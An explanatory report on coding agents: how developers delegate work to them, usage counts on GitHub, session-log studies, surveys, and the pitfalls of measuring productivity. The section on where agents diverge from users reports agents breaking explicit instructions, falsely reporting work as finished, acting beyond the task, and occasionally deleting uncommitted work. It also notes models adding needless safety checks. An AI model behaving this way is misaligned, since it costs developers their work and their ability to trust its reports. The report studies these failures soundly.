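# AI Agents in Practice: How Developers Use Coding Agents and How Reliability Is Measured

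## What a coding agent is and what is disputed

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and changes a software project's files, runs commands and acts on the results, over many steps. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, define it as a large language model (a program that produces text and code in answer to written instructions) combined with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. AI agents have spread furthest in software, yet the people who build, use and study them disagree about how much useful work they do. Some of that disagreement is over facts, but a good deal of it arises because people mean different things by "agent" and "work".

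### From a bug report to a pull request

A programmer using a chatbot pastes its code into the project, runs it, copies any error message back into the chat, and tries again. An agent's harness does these steps instead. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, defines coding agents by this loop, in which a model writes code and tools then compile, run or test it.

Suppose an online shop's software gives an invoice dated 31 January, payable after one month, a due date of 3 March. The code adds one to the month, gets 31 February, and carries the three extra days into March. A customer complains, and an employee records the complaint as an issue on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. An issue is an entry in a project's list of faults and requests. A developer assigns the issue to an agent.

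The harness sends the model the text of the issue, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to search the project for "due date". The harness runs the search, adds the matching lines to the text and sends everything back. The model's next reply is a request for the file that computes the date, and the one after that contains an edit that adds a line capping the day at the last day of the month. The model then requests a run of the project's tests, which are small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. One test fails because the page for gift vouchers uses the same function with dates in another format, and the new line crashes on them. The harness adds the error message to the text, the model produces a second edit, and the harness runs the tests again. Once they pass, the model adds a test for 31 January and a summary,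 and the harness submits the change for review.

This small case shows two weaknesses. First, the model can only receive a limited amount of text, so in a long session the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. *Claude Code #4*, a blog post from early 2026, includes a complaint from a user whose agent was close to fixing a bug when this happened and was of little use afterwards. Second, the loop depends on its tests. If nobody had written a test for gift vouchers, the agent would have submitted a change that broke them.

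Studies of coding agents count work at different stages between saving code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual order. A developer first saves a set of related changes as a commit, which has a short description and which anyone on the project can later reverse. The developer adds commits to a branch, a line of work separate from the main codebase, then opens a pull request to submit the branch for review. Colleagues may ask for changes and, if satisfied, merge the branch, or accept it into the main codebase. From time to time the team packages the code as a release, a numbered version for users. The invoice fix might take two commits and one pull request, and reach customers in a release with forty other changes. Willison (2026) reports that most changes to his projects now arrive as pull requests that Claude Code or Codex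 opened. He keeps adding commits to a pull request until the feature is complete, then merges it.

### Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents

AI coding tools came in three generations, and results from one do not carry over to the next. Autocomplete suggests the next lines while the developer types. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely used autocomplete tool based on a language model. Cursor and Amazon CodeWhisperer followed in the spring of 2023, and later that year Copilot and Cursor added a chat window inside the editor.

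Interactive agents arrived in early 2025, including Claude Code in February. They run the loop described above on the developer's machine while the developer watches, approves edits and interrupts when the work goes wrong. Some, such as Cursor, work inside the editor, and others run from a command line. Demirer and colleagues call these "sync agents".

An autonomous agent, also called an "async agent", takes a task and returns a finished change. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue as they would assign one to a colleague. The agent then starts up on a rented cloud machine, edits and tests the code, and pushes its commits to a draft pull request. The developer gets a notification when it is done. Codex works similarly, but the developer sets the task on OpenAI's website.

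For the invoice bug, autocomplete would have saved some typing once the developer had found the faulty line. An interactive agent would have found the line too, and an autonomous agent would have delivered the pull request while the developer did something else. The developer would check each suggested line with autocomplete, each step with an interactive agent, and the finished change with an autonomous one. The boundary between the two kinds of agent is blurry, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, because Codex and Claude Code run in either mode. In practice, the modes differ in the size of the task and how closely someone watches. A count of "Claude Code users" therefore mixes people who read every edit with people who read only the result. Ververs and colleagues studied the writings of four early adopters from 2025, then surveyed developers in 2026, and found that agents had taken on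 a much larger share of the activity while humans remained accountable.

### Three claims that can come apart

Someone who says that coding agents work may mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others: that developers use them, that they do tasks correctly and repeatably, or that using them produces more finished software.

Coding agents can be heavily used and still produce poor results. In early 2025 Anthropic analysed 500,000 coding-related interactions and classed 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation, in which the AI performs the task directly, compared with 49% in its ordinary chat product. These figures are good evidence of what people delegate, but they don't measure whether the code was right, since a conversation that ended in a useless change counts as much as one that ended in a good one.

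An agent that solves a task today may fail on it tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, tested agents built on 14 models, running each task five times with reworded instructions. Accuracy had risen substantially over 18 months of model releases, but reliability had risen only modestly, and scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30% to 75%. The tasks were general assistance and customer service, so the figures may not hold for programming, where tests catch some failures. Their distinction between augmentation and automation does apply to programming. An unreliable agent may be good enough for interactive use, where a person reviews every suggestion, but it should not run unattended.

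Finished output is furthest from the agent's own work. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who had adopted all three generations of tools made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Even a complete, running program may fall short of what users need. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, made this point in a November 2026 post, quoted by Willison, about agents that had rewritten curl in another programming language. The agents turned 185,000 lines of code into 340,000 in just over three weeks. During that time, the curl project fixed just over 200 bugs, and none of the rewrites has those fixes. Stenberg asked whether the rewrites would keep up with the project.

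### The main positions

The laboratories and many enthusiasts hold that all three claims are true, or nearly so. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, has said that "pretty much 100%" of his team's code comes from it, as addyo reports in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that individual employees produced more after adopting new tools. Anthropic sells the product, which is a reason for caution, but the study also dwells on a limitation that a pure sales pitch would be unlikely to emphasize. It found that human attention is the bottleneck, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

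At the other end are sceptics who see "agent" as a new label for existing technology. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing term since the 1950s, when John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name for the work in a grant proposal. She sees grouping chess programs, protein prediction and text generators under one name as part of that marketing. She does not single out coding agents, but her argument extends easily to a word as loose as "agent", and some vendors do practise agent washing, selling chatbots, scripts or older automation under the new name. Her criticism of the label gives buyers good reason to ask what a product does, but it is not evidence that a system that does search, edit and test code fails to fix bugs.

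Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between these camps. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Fixing the invoice bug is verifiable because a test can check whether the date is right, while deciding whether the shop should offer monthly invoices is open-ended.

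Their evidence for the chasm comes from research, which is harder than most software work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both results. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data, and they answered criticism by adding caveats. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have favoured their own approach. The team also concedes that some of its members are known for a position in this debate. The result deserves some weight as a warning about judgement over long projects, but it is weak evidence about everyday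 programming.

The argument about bottlenecks depends less on experiments, since part of it is arithmetic. If agents do half the work of a project a hundred times faster and people do the other half at the old speed, the project still takes just over half as long as before. The open questions are what share of the work people do and whether they will keep doing it.

### Karpathy's change of view

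The programmer Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, moved most of the way from doubt to enthusiasm about agents in about four months. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, why he spoke of a decade of agents when others spoke of a year. (Greg Brockman of OpenAI had declared 2025 the year of agents, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.) Karpathy replied that an agent should be like an employee or an intern, and that by this standard "they just don't work". They could not, for instance, remember what someone had told them. He thought it would take about ten years to get there, and that the industry was passing off "slop" as something amazing.

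In the same conversation, he said he used Claude and Codex daily. He complained most about their work on nanochat, a project of about 8,000 lines that builds a small ChatGPT-like system from start to finish. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added needless safety checks and used outdated functions. He called them "not net useful" for that project, and autocomplete remained his "sweet spot". He did find them useful for routine code and for rewriting one component in Rust, a language he knew less well, because he had tests and an older version to compare against.

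By late January 2026, he had himself gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand and with autocomplete to leaving about 80% to agents. The shift took a few weeks, and he called it the biggest change to his way of working in two decades of programming. In February he wrote, with some caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The timing fits the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which Ververs and colleagues also treat as a turning point in reliability.

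Karpathy took back less than the contrast suggests. In the January post he still advised programmers to watch the models "like a hawk" on any code they care about, and he dismissed the excitement about swarms of agents as too much for the moment. The mistakes were now "subtle conceptual errors", most often a wrong assumption that the model had built on without checking, which sounds like a milder form of the trouble with nanochat. The question had also shifted from whether an agent could work as an employee to whether it was useful as a tool for long programming tasks. Within a day or so of the October interview, Willison (2025) pointed out that Karpathy's definition of an agent differed from Willison's own. Karpathy's later posts do not credit agents with the lasting memory and many other abilities an employee needs, but in his hands they had gone from failing at long programming tasks to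 succeeding.

Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). The posts came before the job, but the job could have influenced anything he has written since. His testimony is valuable evidence on whether agents can do demanding work for an expert, but it is one man's experience and doesn't show how much more software anyone ships.

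### Kinds of evidence, and how to compare without a lottery

Usage logs, or telemetry, are records that a tool's maker collects automatically, and they show who delegates which tasks. Surveys show what people believe they gain. According to an August 2026 study by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Ververs and colleagues, productivity at least doubled at 25% of organisations and fell at 30%.

Developers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, which is why randomised experiments matter. In these, chance decides who gets the tool, or on which tasks. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled three such trials of autocomplete with 4,867 developers and found that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. A trial of early-2025 tools by the research organisation METR found that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI, although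 they thought it had made them 20% faster. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* reports that when METR tried again, many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. This produces a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people who enter a study differ from those who stay out.

Other researchers follow a company's teams before and after it introduces a tool, or count commits, pull requests and releases across thousands of public projects. Some check agent-written code for faults and needless complexity. Benchmarks automatically grade answers to a fixed set of tasks, and reliability tests repeat the tasks to see whether the agent succeeds again. Companies also publish figures about themselves, often without a comparison group.

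Where developers choose their own tools, researchers commonly turn to a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that developers who adopt an agent go from 10 pull requests a month to 14. Over the same months, developers who do not adopt go from 10 to 12, perhaps because a holiday season has ended. The adopters' gain of 4 includes the 2 that came to everybody, so the estimated effect of the agent is

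(14 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 2.

Without the agent the adopters would have reached 12, which makes the effect about 17%. A plain before-and-after comparison would have given 40%.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the agent the adopters would also have gone from 10 to 12. Nobody can observe whether this is true. If the adopters took up the agent because they had a busy month ahead, and would have reached 13 anyway, the true effect is 1, half the estimate. The estimate can also be too low. If some supposed non-adopters use an AI tool on a private account, and this raises the group's average from 12 to 13, the estimate falls to 1 when the true effect is 2.

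Researchers have ways to limit both errors. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) dates each open-source project's adoption from its first agent-generated pull request and compares the project with matched projects month by month. Demirer and colleagues match each adopter with a developer who was about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and check that the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. They also run the same analysis on coding tools that contain no AI. If adopting one of those seemed to raise output just as much, the method would be measuring how busy developers were, not the effect of AI. They limit hidden use by drawing comparison developers from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. However, anything else that changed for programmers between the two years can then affect the estimate.

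## Usage logs: how developers work with agents

Researchers can measure the use of coding agents in public code without surveying developers, because projects that use an agent often contain a file of instructions for it, and many agents sign the commits they help write. To study how developers work with agents, researchers use session logs, which record what the developer typed, what the agent did and sometimes which lines of code ended up in the project.

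### Counting agents on GitHub

In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of 63 agents. They looked for instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, commits that name an agent as author or co-author, branches with names such as "copilot/fix-", and pull requests with an agent's label. They left out copies of other projects, inactive projects, and any with fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), 100 commits or 5,000 lines of code. To test the method, they checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand. Clear false alarms made up 2% of the commits and almost none of the files or pull requests.

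On 21 February 2026, 15,467 of the projects had an agent's file, or a setting that keeps such a file out of public view. Another 12,951 had no such file but did have commits with an agent's trace. Together they make up 22.20% of the sample, which is the cautious estimate. The higher one starts from the fact that only 61.03% of the projects with files also had visible agent commits. If the commit search misses the same share of projects without files, the true number of those is

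12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220.

Adding the 15,467 gives 36,687 projects, or 28.66%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. It could well be too high, because the developers of some projects with a file but no agent commits may have tried an agent once and dropped it.

A project can count as an adopter while using agents very little. In the median project with visible agent commits, only 6.7% of commits since adoption showed traces of an agent. Adoption was most common among young projects, with agent files in 26% of the youngest tenth compared with 8% of the oldest. Large projects are more likely than small ones to have these files, but agents account for a smaller share of their commits.

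Agent-assisted commits also differ from human ones. The median agent-assisted commit adds 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit. In a sample of 790 commits that Claude Code co-wrote, 36% added features and 7% were chores such as updating dependencies. An earlier study of human commits found that 17% added features and 31% were chores. Part of the gap is probably due to the projects being young, and simpler bots already do many of the chores.

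Public traces miss a lot of agent use. Codex does not sign its commits, Claude Code has a setting that turns the signature off, and some developers prefer to commit by hand after checking the agent's work. Private company code is missing altogether, and employers are more likely than hobbyists to pay for heavy use. The count can also overstate agent use, because a signature shows that an agent took part in a commit but not how much of it the agent wrote. Robbes and colleagues think an undercount is more likely, which seems right for the number of projects.

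Adoption sped up after Claude Code's launch in late February 2025 and again in mid-May, slowed in the autumn, and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. In a broad sample of GitHub projects, the estimated share with agent activity rose from 16–23% at the end of October 2025 to 22–29% in February 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share has more than doubled since late 2025, but the evidence in its footnote is a follow-up that found rates more than twice as high among projects created after the October count. New projects adopt agents more than old ones anyway, so this doesn't show that the overall share doubled.

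In August 2026, *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* presented a collection of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public projects. These files describe what a piece of software should do, and an agent reads them before it writes the code. The size of the collection suggests that working through agents had become a habit for many people, but updating the 22–29% rate would require a count of comparable projects that lack such files.

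### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions determined the goal, the general approach and when the work was finished. Execution decisions determined the details, such as which files to edit and which commands to use. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

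A typical session had about four turns, each consisting of a message from the user and the work that followed. Claude took around ten actions per message, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about eight when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when it controlled execution and also made most of the planning decisions.

People used 56% of the sessions to write, fix or test code, or to run other agents. They used the rest to operate software, explore and plan, analyse data and write documents. Over the seven months, the share of sessions for fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Agents may have been breaking less code, or people may have been bringing them other kinds of work, and the logs are consistent with both explanations.

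Anthropic measured success in two ways. For "judged success", a model read the transcript and decided whether the person had achieved their goal. "Verified success" also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached at least partial success 89% of the time but verified success only 34% of the time. The 34% figure is surely too low as a success rate, since many useful sessions end without hard evidence. The 89% figure depends entirely on a model's reading of the transcript.

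Expertise in the task mattered more than being a programmer. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert, even if they have never used Python. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a novice. People outside software reached verified success in 29% of their code-producing sessions, five points below software professionals. The gap by task expertise was wider, with novices reaching verified success in 15% of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5–7% of the others.

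Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, which rules out some obvious alternative explanations. But the model judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. A user may therefore look more expert just because the session went smoothly. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is less certain.

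Anthropic also sells the product, and one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the grading. The company checked the labels for type of work against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. This supports the labels for what people were doing, but doesn't test whether they succeeded. The transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot regrade them. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The study also leaves out sessions without a person in the conversation, which are a substantial share of all activity, so its finding that people are in charge of planning applies only to interactive agents.

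### What developers type and what they keep

Outsiders can examine the same kind of work in public logs. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot inside their editors. The developers had installed a tool that saves chat histories and had published them with their code. The sessions run from September 2024 to March 2026, so the earliest predate the agents of 2025. Two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor, and the sessions are better evidence about hobbyists and early enthusiasts than about large companies.

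The median session contained three messages from the developer. Only 6% of messages were requests to build something new, while 25% were requests to change existing or half-finished work and 24% were reports that something was broken. Developers rarely wrote a full specification at the start. They asked for something, looked at the result and asked for a correction, sometimes in as few words as "Nope, still gray." When the program failed, they usually described what they saw or pasted the error message, and left the agent to find the cause.

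This explains how a person can make most of the planning decisions without planning much in advance, since the plan emerges from their corrections. Tang and colleagues point out a risk in working this way, which is that if the agent writes, explains and checks the code, nobody independent is left to catch its mistakes.

Developers throw away a large part of what agents write. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected logs from people who chose to publish their sessions and mostly used agents from the command line. It traced individual lines by replaying every edit and comparing the result with the commit. In the first release, in April 2026, the collection held about 6,000 sessions, and 44% of the code that agents produced survived into commits. By September, it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and the figure had risen to 59%. Users had left out about 30% of the agents' code,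 and the agents themselves had overwritten most of the other code that did not survive.

The rise may not be due entirely to better models, because the sample also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Survival is also an ambiguous measure, since developers may learn from experiments whose code they discard and may keep code that nobody has read.

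The sessions fall into three groups according to who wrote the committed code. In 41% of them, the agent wrote practically all of it, which is known as "vibe coding", a term Karpathy coined in February 2025. In 25%, the human wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. In the remaining 34%, both contributed. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. It was the most expensive way to work, at a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when both wrote code. This does not prove that sharing the work saves money, since people may choose vibe coding for different tasks.

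Even then, developers stayed involved. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of all turns in Claude Code sessions. The rate was similar whoever wrote the code. Claude Code stopped to ask a question on about 3% of turns. The median turn lasted 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

A model also rated how well each session went, and gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100. This is close to Anthropic's figure for partial success, but both figures probably overstate how well the agents did. If a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, the logging tool never publishes the session. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a further 20% of sessions had ended this way and scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73 to 59.

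### Where agents diverge from what developers want

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers object to. It combines an updated version of the editor collection with 5,785 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat, for a total of 20,574 sessions. Because the data come from the same sources as the two earlier studies, they are not independent evidence, but the analysis is new. A model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and quoted the lines that showed it. A second pass discarded nearly half of the episodes for lack of support. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93% as genuine.

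That left 16,118 episodes of seven main forms. An episode can take more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Example | All episodes | In editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread the request | Built endless scrolling where the developer wanted separate pages | 27% | 28% | 24% |
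| Misreported its own work | Reported a feature as finished when it still failed | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | Broke a part of the program that had worked before | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed stored temporary data for a fault in one file | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the task | Changed code when the developer had asked for an explanation | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Botched a command | Ran a check on the wrong target | 3% | 2% | 4% |

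Plain coding errors rank only fourth. The list may understate them, because a developer can fix a small bug in the editor without messaging the agent, whereas stopping an agent that has ignored an instruction usually takes a message. Even so, broken rules and false reports matter to anyone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of divergence per message fell, but broken rules and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards passing tests more readily than following instructions or reporting honestly, because the latter two are harder to measure.

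In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, fewer than one in a thousand, caused damage that was hard to undo. In one of these, the agent rewrote a project's saved history and deleted uncommitted work. Damage spread beyond the code more often on the command line, where agents also deploy programs and change outside services.

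In 91% of the episodes whose resolution appeared in the log, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. In 3%, it corrected itself unprompted. The 3% is a poor measure of how often agents correct themselves, because the study counts a divergence only if the developer objected to it, so mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed on its own would mostly be missing from the data.

Different definitions also explain why the later study seems to contradict Baumann and colleagues. They found that users objected after roughly 46% of prompts, while the later study found about five breakdown episodes per 100 messages in command-line sessions, most of them from the same source. Baumann and colleagues count every correction, including when a user supplies a missing detail. The later study requires quoted evidence of a breakdown and can combine several objections into one episode. A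 "failure rate" for coding agents is therefore unclear unless its definition is given.

### Whole tasks, divided tasks and shared roles

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor on 33 issues. Some developers gave the agent the whole issue at once, and others split it into smaller tasks. According to Robbes and colleagues, those who split the work were more successful, and the main obstacle was that the agent lacked project-specific knowledge. Supplying that knowledge helped. The group was small and the agents dated from early 2025, so the advantage of splitting may have shrunk since. The need for project knowledge is more likely to last, because much of that knowledge is not written down.

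A developer's position in a project also affects what they delegate to agents. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 closed, agent-assisted pull requests, with data up to August 2025. They ranked developers by the share of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth "core" and the rest "peripheral". The two groups used agents at similar rates, though some peripheral developers used them far more than anyone else. Core developers favoured documentation and tests, while peripheral developers spread their requests evenly over bug fixes, features, documentation and tests.

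Peripheral developers were also more likely than core developers to merge an agent's change without running the project's automatic checks. Core developers, who knew the code best, thus gave agents a narrower range of work and verified it more consistently. They also carry more of the responsibility when something breaks, so the difference should not be read as one of skill alone.

The division of responsibility between developers and agents has changed least. In 2025, the four early adopters studied by Ververs and colleagues (Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison) kept decisions about purpose, architecture and quality for themselves and delegated much of the implementation. In August and September 2026, the researchers asked 242 people, 171 of them agent users, who should do each of 19 tasks, from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". The early adopters'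 writings supported predictions for 15 of the tasks. Among agent users, only two predictions clearly failed. In both cases, the four had reserved the work for humans in 2025, but the agent users thought it should be shared. One of these shifts depends on agents' better handling of background information, and the other on their better planning.

Users and non-users agreed almost unanimously that developers must take responsibility for an agent's mistakes. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the exact proportions mean little. The questions were also about who *should* do the work rather than who does it. Together with the session logs, though, the answers suggest that the boundary between developers' and agents' work is moving into planning, where Anthropic still found people making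 most of the decisions.

### A typical session and a delegated task

In an ordinary session at the online shop with the faulty invoices, a developer might want the order page to show a delivery date. The developer's first message is a paragraph that explains where the shop stores the date and tells the agent not to change the shared page layout. In about ten actions, the agent searches the project, reads several files, edits two, runs the tests and reports that the page is ready.

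The developer opens the page and writes that the date is missing on phones. The agent fixes this by changing the shared layout, which it was told not to change. In the third message, the developer points this out, and the agent undoes the change and puts the fix elsewhere. In the fourth, the developer tells it to commit. About 60 of every 100 lines the agent wrote are in the commit. The developer decided what the page should show and when it was good enough, while the agent chose the files and wrote the code. The example is invented, and its numbers come from different groups of users, but each step is common in the logs.

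Delegating a task to an autonomous agent involves much less conversation. Suppose a core contributor assigns the agent an issue asking for more tests of the gift-voucher page. The agent works on its own machine and opens a pull request. The automatic checks pass, and the contributor merges the change unmodified and without comment. In the data of Cynthia and colleagues, only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests had any review comments, and developers left about 74% unmodified. Some of the changes without comments were no doubt too simple to need discussion. Others may have been merged without a careful reading, but the lack of comments doesn't distinguish between the two.

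### What the developer would have done anyway

None of these logs contains the same developer doing the same task without an agent, so even a large change around adoption is hard to interpret. Quispe and Xu (2026) show this in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*. Both researchers have ties to GitHub, which sells its own coding agent. They followed 5,346 developers for 28 months and dated each one's adoption from the first commit that named Claude as co-author. In that month, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before. They compared these developers with others who adopted later.

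When Quispe and Xu removed every commit that Claude had signed, about two-thirds of the rise remained, so it did not come only from counting the agent's own commits. But some developers may have adopted the agent because they had already decided to use a new language. A developer who plans to build something in Rust, for example, may install Claude Code because Rust is unfamiliar. Some of the new languages would then have appeared without the agent. Quispe and Xu therefore describe their results as associations, not settled effects.

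The session studies have the same gap. A survival rate of 59% does not show whether the developer could have written the surviving lines faster by hand. A verified success may be a task that would have taken ten minutes anyway, or one that nobody would have attempted. The delivery date took four messages, but the log cannot show how long it would have taken without the agent.

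## Surveys: what developers and managers report

Researchers can use surveys to ask developers how the work would have gone without the agent, which session logs don't show. The answers are guesses and depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months. To measure speed, respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. They also gave three estimates of the value of their work: how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would have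 to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median gain in speed was threefold, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027 (a forecast).

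Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of an academic who makes a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up 4 hours of a 40-hour week, and AI makes no difference to the other 36, the academic gets through

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

weeks' worth of tasks in one week. By the speed measure, AI has almost quadrupled the academic's output. But without AI the academic would not have made the website at all, and if it is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the week has produced no extra value. Speed can also understate the benefit, when AI makes possible some valuable task that was previously out of reach, but METR expects it to overstate the benefit on the whole.

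The answers about value were also inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should say that they would have produced half the value without it, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this person's gain was more in quantity than in value.

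METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They know how badly developers misjudged their own speed in METR's earlier trial, so they may have lowered their estimates towards the truth, or too far. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, the other respondents' figures are too high, but by an unknown amount.

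### Use, trust and frustration

The largest recent survey, with 30,903 responses, comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. Among AI users, 66% use coding agents, most often Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. They mainly use AI to write code in familiar areas (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

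Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a smaller survey of about 1,100 people in April. In that survey, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. However, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely by itself. The 2025 questionnaire defined agents as software that operates with little or no human intervention, and many of the new users would hardly count under that definition. Most of them probably work with interactive agents.

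Longer trends are less reliable. The share of developers using any AI tool rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the survey changed its question in 2026, from AI "in your development process" to AI in "your role at work", with a list of tools to tick. The survey also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. The number of responses fell from about 49,000 to 31,000. Stack Overflow finds respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and many developers now visit the site less because AI answers their simple questions. The heaviest AI users may therefore be among the least likely to see the survey.

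The change of wording matters most for trust, because it makes the 2025 and 2026 figures hard to compare. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". In 2025 developers rated the accuracy of AI output on a scale from high trust to high distrust, and 46% distrusted it. In 2026 they chose among statements, and the most popular, at 48%, was that they trust the output when they can easily verify it. A developer who checks every line because the agent is often wrong could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and this statement in 2026 without changing their mind. Only 7% in 2026 trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions. The question about attitudes to AI tools changed less, and the share of developers with a favourable attitude went from 60% to 62%.

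The complaints are consistent with this conditional trust. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 66% of respondents had encountered solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took longer. By April 2026, the share with strong concerns about agents' accuracy had fallen from 57% to 47%, which suggests real improvement, although the later survey group was much smaller. Stack Overflow gains from both the popularity of AI and doubts about its accuracy, because it licenses its answers to AI developers and sells companies a product that supplies AI with trusted knowledge.

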